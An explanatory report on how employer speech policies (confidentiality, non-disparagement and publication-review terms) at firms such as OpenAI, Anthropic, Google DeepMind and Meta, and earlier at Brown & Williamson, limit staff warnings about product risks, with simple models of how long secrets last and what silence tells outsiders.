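# How employer speech policies shape outside knowledge of risks inside technology firms

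## How employers limit what staff can say, and how warnings reach the public

An employer speech policy is any contract term, rule or practice that limits what an employer's current or former staff say to outsiders. These policies affect public safety because the people who build or test a product are often the first to learn that it can hurt someone, and their employer sets the rules on whom they may tell. Scientists and engineers at tobacco, oil, drug and aircraft companies have been in that position. Disputes over these policies have now reached the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

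Outsiders have few ways to learn about the risks of AI systems other than from staff. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. They add that the United States had mostly not required alternatives such as safety tests before release and outside audits. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that their companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, and had no obligation to share any of it with civil society. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, said in a London lecture in November 2026 that "The people who know are on the inside", according to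 Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026). All of these people want stronger protection for those who speak. Their premise that insiders know the most is sound for test results and internal incidents, but weaker for harms that appear only once millions of people use a product, which a doctor or an outside researcher may notice first.

### Five kinds of speech policy

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case that helps distinguish the policies. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal safety test then shows that the model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards). Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its staff think attackers could easily get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Suppose the engineer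 who ran the test wants to tell someone.

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. It bars an engineer from disclosing an unpublished test result, whether to praise the company or to criticize it. It doesn't cover public material, so the engineer could still tell a reporter that the company's published safety claims look poorly supported.

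A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover opinions and facts that are already public, and the exit agreements that OpenAI pressed on departing staff until 2024 covered both. An engineer who kept every secret could still breach such a clause by calling the company's safeguards weak.

Publication review requires researchers to get the company's approval before they submit or release a paper. The company may refuse the paper, delay it or ask for different wording, and outside scientists see only what it approves. Review can stop even work that contains no secrets and criticises nobody, such as a general method for measuring whether a model can write attack code.

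Public-comment rules determine who may speak to the press, post online, sign letters or testify about the company's work. The speaker's identity matters more than the content, so an engineer who explains the company's own press release to a journalist without permission may break the rules, even if the explanation is neutral.

Internal reporting channels, unlike the other policies, give staff a way to raise a concern, whether with a manager, through a hotline or with the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft, for example, as telling employees that they can report concerns about its AI safety framework "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". A channel limits speech when the company makes it the only permitted way to raise a concern, or makes staff wait for an answer before they go anywhere else. In the hypothetical case,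 the managers who approved the release might then also decide whether the engineer's report goes any further.

### Routes to the public

A hazard known inside a company can come out in several ways, and each runs into different policies.

| Route | What outsiders get | Policies in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | Evidence that other scientists can check | Publication review, confidentiality agreement |
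| A public resignation | An insider's judgement, often with little detail | Non-disparagement clause, confidentiality agreement |
| A report to a regulator | Nothing at first, later perhaps an inspection or a penalty | Confidentiality agreement, where the law does not override it |
| A leak | Documents or an anonymous account | Confidentiality agreement, public-comment rule |
| A lawsuit | Internal documents that come out through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents | Confidentiality agreement, secrecy terms in a settlement |
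| Detection by outsiders | Independent tests, measurements or accident records | None directly, though staff may fear to answer questions |

AI staff have raised concerns most visibly by resigning. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate hearing about resigning from OpenAI after losing faith that the companies would make responsible decisions on their own about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military and Israeli government contracts. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she then criticised the company publicly despite a lifetime non-disparagement agreement.

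People who leave this way often hold back their best evidence. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee says little about private conversations and admits that this "cut content which would have supported my arguments". The 2024 open letter also lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found just one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. That may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether people who give a warning have evidence they can't share or have little evidence at all.

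Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that leaks and confessions, even detailed ones, do not reliably persuade experts or the press, because dubious confessions are common too. Sceptics can examine a scientific paper or a memo produced in court. At least for technical hazards, this is a reason to worry more about policies that stop staff from sharing documents and data than about policies that stop them from sharing opinions.

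Contracts can also deter people from reporting to a regulator. *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that restrictions on NDAs substantially increased whistleblower-initiated inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Contracts can also hinder outside reviewers whom a company invites in, though less severely. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may worry that talking to a reviewer breaches their contract, and recommends that managers specify what staff may share and arrange credibly anonymous interviews.

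### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private, the most familiar being to protect trade secrets. A training method that took years to develop loses much of its value once a competitor has it. Bullock and Arnold favour whistleblower protection but warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to rivals with impunity.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy in AI than in most industries. A working jailbreak, or a hole in the defences around a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), helps an attacker as soon as it is public. In its framework, Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification while minimising "information hazards", meaning true information that makes harm easier. The same sentence also lets the company withhold "commercially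 sensitive information", and an outsider has no way to check which reason explains a given omission.

Employers also restrict disclosure to protect privacy, since internal records contain customers' data and colleagues' unguarded remarks. Much internal work is also unfinished. An alarming first result may come from a bug in the test, and researchers who expect every draft to leak will write fewer candid drafts. OpenAI appealed to this kind of trust in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

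All of this supports confidentiality agreements, and publication review of limited length and scope. It gives almost no support to a clause that forbids criticism based on public facts, because such criticism reveals no secrets. The best argument for such a clause is that a former insider's criticism carries unusual authority, and the company may be unable to rebut it without revealing confidential material. The Bing complaint shows that this argument has some merit, but it would justify a much narrower promise than lifelong silence. Google has evidently decided that it does not need a lifelong promise. It recently removed the part of its hiring contracts that extended the ban on criticism beyond employment, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), although the old contracts still contain it.

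In return, the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. They also agreed that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous process, provided that it reached the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The remaining disagreement is largely about who decides when a danger justifies revealing a secret, and what staff may do while no such process exists.

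### How long a secret lasts

A simple model shows how a speech policy could delay a warning. The inputs are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that *n* insiders know of a hazard, and that each speaks out with probability *p* in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay quiet for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance that the hazard is public by then is

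1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

With 20 insiders and *p* at 2%, the secret has a 33% chance of coming out in the first year, and the median wait is 1.7 years. If a policy makes everyone half as willing to talk, *p* falls to 1%, the first-year chance falls to 18%, and the median wait doubles to 3.4 years. On these numbers, the secret still probably comes out within four years.

That conclusion assumes that insiders decide independently whether to speak, which is false if all 20 have signed the same clause and fear the same legal department. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the clause silences everyone and an even chance that it deters nobody, in which case each person speaks with probability 4% a year. The average *p* is still 2%, and the chance of a warning in the first year falls only a little, from 33% to 28%. After ten years, however, the chance is 98% under the independent model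 and 50% under the shared-clause model. Under the shared-clause model, waiting longer or adding insiders who sign the same contract cannot raise the chance above 50%.

Other pressures affect the whole group. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* mentions a rising company valuation, which rewards all employees and so gives each a reason to keep quiet. Dismissals can also discourage those who remain. The three former OpenAI researchers feared that the company's messages about their firing had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly. A clause can have this effect even if it is invalid. One DeepMind employee told the *Washington Post* that even "if it's not enforceable", the lifetime ban's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

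Employees' influence on one another can also encourage disclosure. After Liguori left, other British employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, six of them anonymously. Warnings may therefore arrive in bursts, with long gaps between them.

Real values of *p* are very hard to estimate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, derived them from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left syphilis patients untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimates run from about 4 in a million to 2.45 in 10,000 per insider per year. Even at the highest estimate, the median wait for a leak from a group of 20 insiders would be about 140 years. But Grimes deliberately counted far more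 people than can have known. He based the FBI estimate on 500 forensic staff. If only the 28 agents who did the disputed hair analysis are counted, the same method gives roughly 0.4% a year, and the median wait for a group of 20 falls to about eight years.

Grimes's model also uses a somewhat different formula from the one above, and Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought the mathematics was wrong. The formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year however many people share the secret, so 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for about three years before exposure became 95% likely. For a group of 20, the two formulas nearly agree. A deeper limitation of both is that they treat leaks as independent events in a process with no memory, an assumption that Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*,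 makes explicit.

Hagen's main objection is that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so a sample of exposed ones may make insiders look more talkative than they are. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks the cautious headcounts more than make up for it. Hagen's worry seems more serious when a company confines a hazard to one small team, because few people know about it (*n* is low) and a single contract keeps each of them unlikely to disclose it (*p* is low).

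### What silence tells an outsider

Speech policies also change what outsiders can infer when nobody speaks. In another invented example, 30 of 100 companies have a serious hazard, and staff never give false warnings. If staff are free to talk, they warn of a real hazard 80% of the time, so outsiders hear warnings from 24 of the hazardous companies and nothing from the other 6 or the 70 safe ones. The chance that a silent company has a hazard is then 6 in 76, or about 8%.

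If employers gag their staff so that a real hazard leads to a warning only 20% of the time, employees at six of the 30 hazardous companies give a warning and those at the other 24 stay silent. The chance of a hazard at a company with no warning is then 24 in 94, or 26%, only slightly lower than the outsider's initial estimate of 30%. The gag hides 18 more hazards. It also harms the 70 safe companies, whose employees have nothing to report but whose silence now does little to reassure outsiders.

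This assumes the outsider knows about the gag. An outsider who does not will infer 8% from silence, when the right figure is 26%. Outsiders could realistically be unaware of the gag, because some DeepMind employees discovered the lifetime clause only when they reread their own contracts, and Google has not disclosed how many people it covers.

Companies would object to the assumption that staff never raise false alarms. Suppose staff who are free to speak raise them at one safe company in ten. Then 7 of 31 warnings are false, which harms those seven companies, and the other 77% are correct. The chance of a hazard at a company whose staff stay silent rises only from 8% to 9%, so silence is almost as informative as before.

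Research on job seekers, who also try to judge companies from outside, fits this reasoning. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* proposes that as NDAs spread, applicants can infer less about a workplace from a lack of negative information. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor after California, New Jersey and Illinois barred companies from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. Mentions of harassment rose 24% and the average rating fell by about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Ratings fell mostly at firms where they were already low, which made better employers easier to identify.

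Press coverage moved in the same direction. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after state laws weakened NDAs about misconduct, the affected firms received more news coverage than comparison firms. The articles were also more negative and moved share prices more, which suggests that they gave investors new information. Both studies concern misconduct such as harassment, which a worker can describe from experience. An engineer with an unpublished test result needs data to be convincing, and those laws did not allow staff to disclose it, so the effect may differ in size for technical hazards.

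## Non-disparagement clauses tied to pay and shares

Few people would promise lifelong silence for nothing, so employers tie non-disparagement clauses to something the employee wants. Google DeepMind tied its clause to the job itself. Meta tied one to severance, the deal offered to departing employees, and Anthropic mostly did the same. OpenAI required departing staff to sign to keep their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned.

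### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In 2024 OpenAI was a private company valued at about $80 billion, and many of its staff received most of their pay as equity. They could not sell this equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale in which the company lets current and former staff cash in some of their equity. OpenAI could therefore hurt former employees financially by cancelling their equity or excluding them from these sales.

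The contract OpenAI staff had signed earlier mentioned only a "general release", which lawyers normally understand as a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader could have expected a formality. When employees left, OpenAI sent them a separation letter that gave them 60 days to sign the release or lose all their vested units. The release was a long contract that required arbitration of disputes and banned criticism of the company.

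Some people had much less than 60 days, and in at least two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative refused. A second asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

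One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers that instead threatened to exclude anyone who refused to sign from future tender offers. The former employee would have kept the units but had no way to sell them. OpenAI could have carried out this threat and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post meant to list everyone who might have signed the agreement, reproduces its main terms. Signers agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Unlike a defamatory statement, a disparaging one can be true, so signers could break the agreement by saying something accurate. Those who broke it were liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit.

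The post also described a separate "non-interference" clause as a ban on anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had himself signed, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. A note added to the post acknowledged that he could be right. Hilton's reading fits the wording better, since the clause lists relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. A nervous signer without a lawyer might still have assumed that the broader reading was correct.

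The agreement also had to stay secret. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who broke the story on 17 May 2024, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it" (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to resign. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, many current employees did not know the agreements existed.

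OpenAI had used exit agreements of this kind since at least 2017. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the provision threatening equity dated from 2019. A former employee from 2017 pointed out that OpenAI was then a non-profit whose staff had no equity to lose.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation in April 2024 and did not sign the non-disparagement agreement. In an online comment on 11 May, he wrote that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If those estimates are right, refusing to sign would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

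Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" and wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he was prepared to give up most of his wealth just to be free to express opinions and discuss facts that were already public. Few people could afford that, and fewer would choose it, so his case is better evidence of how much the clause required than of what a typical leaver would have said without it.

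*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names three former employees besides Daniel Kokotajlo who were not subject to the agreement, either because they had not signed or because OpenAI had not offered it to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's claim, quoted by AIWI, that "until Daniel Kokotajlo everyone signed" is therefore too strong. Kokotajlo's contribution was to say publicly what refusing could cost. Vox published its report six days after his comment, and Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication.

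### Who signed the documents, and what OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May. Business Insider reported that he confirmed the provision existed, said the company had never "clawed back anyone's vested equity", and promised to remove the provision from its exit papers. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Four days later Vox published documents that, Gizmodo concluded, "suggest Altman did know". Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Those papers allowed the holding company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and to decide who could take part in tender offers. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice-president of people, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat. Brad Lightcap,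 the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement.

Altman's signature shows that the terms had reached the company's most senior people. It doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading every clause. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI knew before Vox published its story, but it told former employees of the change only afterward.

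On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of past employees from their non-disparagement clauses and would drop the clause from its exit papers. The release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee.

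Some of the emails said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. Others released the recipient from the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff but left the rest in place, including the duty to keep the agreement secret. One former employee wanted to announce the release but realised that this would reveal the existence of the agreement, and said nothing until the human resources department gave permission. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, a group that tests AI models, pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

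The exception for mutual clauses probably covers few people, but they are unusually well informed. Piper named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as one of them and thought Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI to found the company, were likely to be others. Hilton made a similar guess. OpenAI could presumably have released these people from their promise not to disparage it while keeping its own promise not to disparage them. Outsiders who read a mild comment about OpenAI from one of them still have to consider that a contract may have softened it.

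### Anthropic's severance terms

The OpenAI story led people to ask about other companies. In mid-2024 someone alleged on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The accuser knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, largely confirmed the practice. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed could now disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He added that nobody had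 ever risked losing vested equity for criticising the company.

McCandlish was less direct about secrecy. He first expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had very explicitly forbidden them to mention it. McCandlish, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, then wrote that "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and repeated that everyone was free to talk about having signed one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

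Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's because a person who turned down severance was no worse off than before the offer, whereas an OpenAI leaver who refused the terms stood to lose property they already owned. Severance clauses also have an ordinary commercial purpose, since a company that dismisses someone for good reason may not want a public argument about it. The founder of one start-up reported finding a ban on criticism and a secrecy clause in standard templates from an investor and a law firm. That purpose would justify a promise not to complain about the dismissal, but it doesn't explain why a former employee should stay quiet years later about something the company has newly announced.

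The promise not to enforce the old agreements covers only "concerns about safety", and signers have to guess whether the company would count a given criticism as one, such as a complaint about military customers.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

DeepMind's clause became public more than two years after OpenAI's. On 3 November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that staff in Britain were protesting against the lifetime ban in their employment contracts. Many had signed it as a condition of being hired, according to Wilkins. They had no inside knowledge of the company at that point, so they could not judge what they might later want to say.

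Google researchers petitioned their managers to remove the non-disparagement clause. Google told the *Post* that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google's recent change to its hiring contracts helps only new staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

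Google's assurance about enforcement does not cover current employees, so a researcher who wants its protection must resign before criticising the company. The assurance is also weaker than the written release OpenAI sent to most former staff in 2024, within a week of the first press report. If Google has no use for the old clause, deleting it would take little more than some paperwork.

Sofia Liguori's resignation, which prompted colleagues to check their contracts, shows what kind of speech a non-disparagement clause can restrict. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori, a research engineer, had worked since 2023 on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. The government contracts she objected to were already public knowledge, so a confidentiality agreement would have been little obstacle to most of what she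 said, but the ban on criticism covered nearly all of it.

She spoke despite worrying about legal action. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) notes that she gave her interview days before the *Post* quoted a Google executive as saying that the company would not enforce the clause against former staff. Her case can't show how many other people the clause stopped from speaking.

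Outside monitoring had not exposed the problem. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates companies on whether they have made clear that their contracts cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In its January 2026 edition, Google and OpenAI each scored 7 out of 10, according to AIWI. Anthropic scored 10, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0. Companies earn these points for public statements. Ten months later, Google staff were finding a lifetime ban in their contracts.

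### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has gone further than the AI laboratories by enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, agreed to the clause in her severance agreement when she left in 2017. Her memoir about the company, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court hearing. On 12 March an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed in its contract claim and ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company.

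Meta said the ruling confirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. But the arbitrator dealt with the contract and made no finding on whether the book was accurate, which he did not need to decide under a non-disparagement clause.

Louise Haigh, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that the penalty came from an agreement she had entered into voluntarily, and that she had not had to pay anything so far. At that rate, 20 critical remarks in a single interview could cost $1 million if each counted as a separate breach.

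The arbitration failed to suppress the book, because the publisher had signed nothing with Meta and kept selling it. *Careless People* sold 60,000 copies in its first week, and news of the order may well have helped. Wynn-Williams also testified to a US Senate subcommittee that April. But the order restricted her more than the book, since she couldn't go on television to defend it, answer Meta's rebuttals or add to her account. A former employee with no finished book or publisher would have much less opportunity to inform the public under such an order.

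### Whether an unenforced clause does harm

OpenAI and Google both defended themselves by saying that they had not used, or would not use, their clauses against former staff. Their argument is that a clause harms nobody if the company never acts on it.

Barnes offers some of the best support for this view in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She had signed OpenAI's release but had always assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers later advised her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, chiefly confidentiality agreements, the laboratories' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. Hilton added that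 some signers may never have noticed the clause.

Barnes also thought signing had "probably had some effect" on her. She wanted a reputation for honoring agreements she had signed, so that laboratories would trust her with confidential information. This effect doesn't depend on enforcement. It is strongest for people who take their promises seriously, whose warnings outsiders would often find most credible.

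Former employees who worry about money may stay silent even if they think enforcement is unlikely. Suppose that one with $1.7 million in vested units sees a 2% chance, a figure invented for illustration, that the company will act if they publish a critical article. Their expected loss is $34,000, while the benefits of the article go mostly to other people. An announcement that the company has never enforced the clause may lower their estimate, but not to zero while the contract remains in force and a later management could change its mind. Before May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had no such announcement and had received emails saying that their equity was at risk.

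Several accounts describe self-censorship directly. Former OpenAI employees told Piper that they remained nervous after the company's first apology because the incorporation papers gave it so many other ways to retaliate. The DeepMind employee who thought the lifetime clause was meant to intimidate people made a similar point. The former employee who waited for permission to mention the release stayed silent because of a term that OpenAI had no evident plan to enforce. This evidence is anecdotal. It comes from people who chose to talk to a reporter or post on a forum, many of them anonymously, and it doesn't show how common self-censorship was.

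How former employees acted after OpenAI released them from the clause is a slightly better test of whether it had kept them quiet. The open letter calling for a right to warn appeared twelve days after the release, and seven of its 13 signatories were former OpenAI employees. One of the seven, Kokotajlo, had never been bound, so the release could have freed at most six, two of whom stayed anonymous. More than 500 people may have signed the exit agreement. If the clause had been holding back a lot of criticism, one would expect more of it to have appeared after the release.

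The timing doesn't prove that the release caused even those six to speak, since the publicity about the clause also brought the group together. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, spoke publicly before the release. On the day of the first Vox report, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had left only that week and had 60 days to decide whether to sign, so he may not have signed anything by then.

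The small response may mean that most former staff had little to criticise, or that their confidentiality agreements still covered what they knew. The lack of detail that Platformer noticed in the letter fits either explanation, but it suggests that removing a non-disparagement clause alone mainly frees people to give opinions.

The Glassdoor study by Sockin and colleagues, though not about AI, offers better evidence that silence clauses affect behaviour because it does not depend on a few volunteers' recollections. But it measured the effect of restricting the clauses, so it cannot separate fear of a lawsuit from a belief that the contract forbade speaking.

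### The list of people free to speak

The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company to say so, to try to find out who was still silenced. Their statements would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. When such a demand arrives, the company can't announce it but can take the notice down.

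The post found over 500 people who might have signed the agreement and only five who had publicly reported their release. It suggested that OpenAI might not have written to everyone. Piper disagreed. She had been in touch with about six former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that they had received it, as did many others. If OpenAI had freed only half of its former staff, the chance that six randomly chosen people would all have been freed is less than 2%. Piper's contacts were not a random sample, but a company would be unlikely to choose people who talk to reporters as the first to free. Her evidence is informal, but it is more persuasive than the low public count.

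So the list failed mainly because people who were free to speak did not say so. Hilton suggested several reasons: lingering legal doubt, reluctance to join a public controversy, and most people's unwillingness to criticise a former employer anyway. With so few replies, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a person's silence. Suppose that 10% of former staff are still bound and that 1% of the others announce that they are free. An outsider's estimate that a particular silent person is bound then rises from 10% to 10.1%. If 90% of those who are free announced it, the estimate would rise to 53%.

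The post's main concern was former OpenAI staff who went on to evaluate or regulate AI companies, including people in senior jobs at the American and British government AI safety institutes. Several of those named replied that they had never signed a non-disparagement agreement, and were removed from that part of the list. Hilton thought the concern was exaggerated, since people in these jobs rarely criticise individual companies in public and some have to give up their equity. Others answered that an evaluator who has secretly promised not to disparage a company has a conflict of interest, even if the promise never influences the work. An official can declare a shareholding so that readers can allow for it, but declaring the promise would have breached OpenAI's original terms.

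## Confidentiality agreements and dismissals for sharing information

The former employees whom OpenAI released from non-disparagement terms in May 2024 were still bound by their confidentiality agreements. When a company finds a hazard through its own tests, the results, related emails and response plans are all company information. A former employee can therefore call the product unsafe, but can't tell a reporter how they know.

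American law treats information as a trade secret only if secrecy gives it economic value and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But employment contracts usually prohibit employees from sharing almost anything non-public about the business, so a record of failed safety tests may be confidential even if it is useless to a competitor.

The employer makes the first decision about what counts as a breach of a confidentiality agreement. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, without proving misconduct. An employee who believes a disclosure was allowed has to make that case after being dismissed, usually without access to the work emails that might support it. The company can also sue for damages or ask a court to order the employee to stop talking.

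A company can sue journalists for inducing someone to break a confidentiality agreement, even if the journalists never signed one themselves. American lawyers call this claim tortious interference with contract. The company must generally show that the defendant knew of a valid contract and intentionally caused someone to break it without adequate justification, and that the company lost money as a result. Truth is a defence to libel, but it doesn't automatically defeat this claim. An accurate report can also cost a company more than a false one, because the company can't refute it.

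### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research and development at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson in January 1989, hoping to develop a less harmful cigarette. He clashed with his managers over that work and over coumarin, a pipe tobacco flavouring that he thought might cause cancer. The company dismissed him on 24 March 1993.

Wigand had already signed a confidentiality agreement. Later that year Brown & Williamson sued him, alleging that he had discussed his severance terms with another employee, and suspended his benefits. Marie Brenner reported in *Vanity Fair* in 1996 that he then signed a stricter, lifelong agreement that almost any remark about the company could breach. He had a daughter with serious medical needs and could not easily give up his health insurance. Brown & Williamson thus used benefits it had already promised him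 to get a broader confidentiality agreement, much as OpenAI later used vested equity.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Wigand began advising the US Food and Drug Administration in confidence. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* also paid him to consult on documents from another tobacco company. In August 1995 he recorded an interview with the programme about his former employer, Brown & Williamson.

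CBS's lawyers advised against broadcasting the interview because Brown & Williamson might sue the network for interfering with Wigand's contract. CBS had paid Wigand for the earlier consulting and promised to cover his costs if the tobacco company sued him for libel, which could make it look as if the network had encouraged him to break the contract. ABC had apologised to Philip Morris that August to settle a $10 billion libel suit. CBS was also about to be sold to Westinghouse, and critics suspected that its executives feared a lawsuit would endanger the sale. On 12 November 1995, *60 Minutes* ran a version of the story without the interview.

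Meanwhile the state of Mississippi was suing the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and its lawyers wanted Wigand's evidence. Brown & Williamson sued him again on 21 November, in Kentucky, and obtained a court order against further disclosures. He still gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) in Mississippi on 29 November, risking jail for contempt of the Kentucky court. He testified that Sandefur had lied to Congress about nicotine. Brown & Williamson denied his allegations and compiled a 500-page dossier attacking his character.

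The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the deposition and published it on 26 January 1996. By the time CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February, most of its content was public, and a claim for damages would have been much harder to make. Brown & Williamson never sued CBS. It dropped its case against Wigand as part of the settlement the tobacco companies negotiated with state attorneys general on 20 June 1997.

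Mississippi's lawsuit did the most to make Wigand's account public, because it gave him a legal setting in which to testify and produced a sworn record. The *Journal* made that record public 58 days later. CBS's caution delayed the interview by only 12 weeks, counting from the broadcast of the edited programme. Nearly three years passed between Wigand's dismissal and the *Journal*'s story, and for most of that time no broadcaster had an interview to suppress. The contracts had their largest effect before the interview, when they limited what Wigand was willing to say in public.

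Another source was Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked on Brown & Williamson's files and secretly copied thousands of pages. The pages reached newspapers in 1994, and the University of California put them online in July 1995. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer called nicotine addictive. These documents had already revealed the basic fact, but Wigand could testify about what executives had known and done recently, which the old documents did not cover.

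### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

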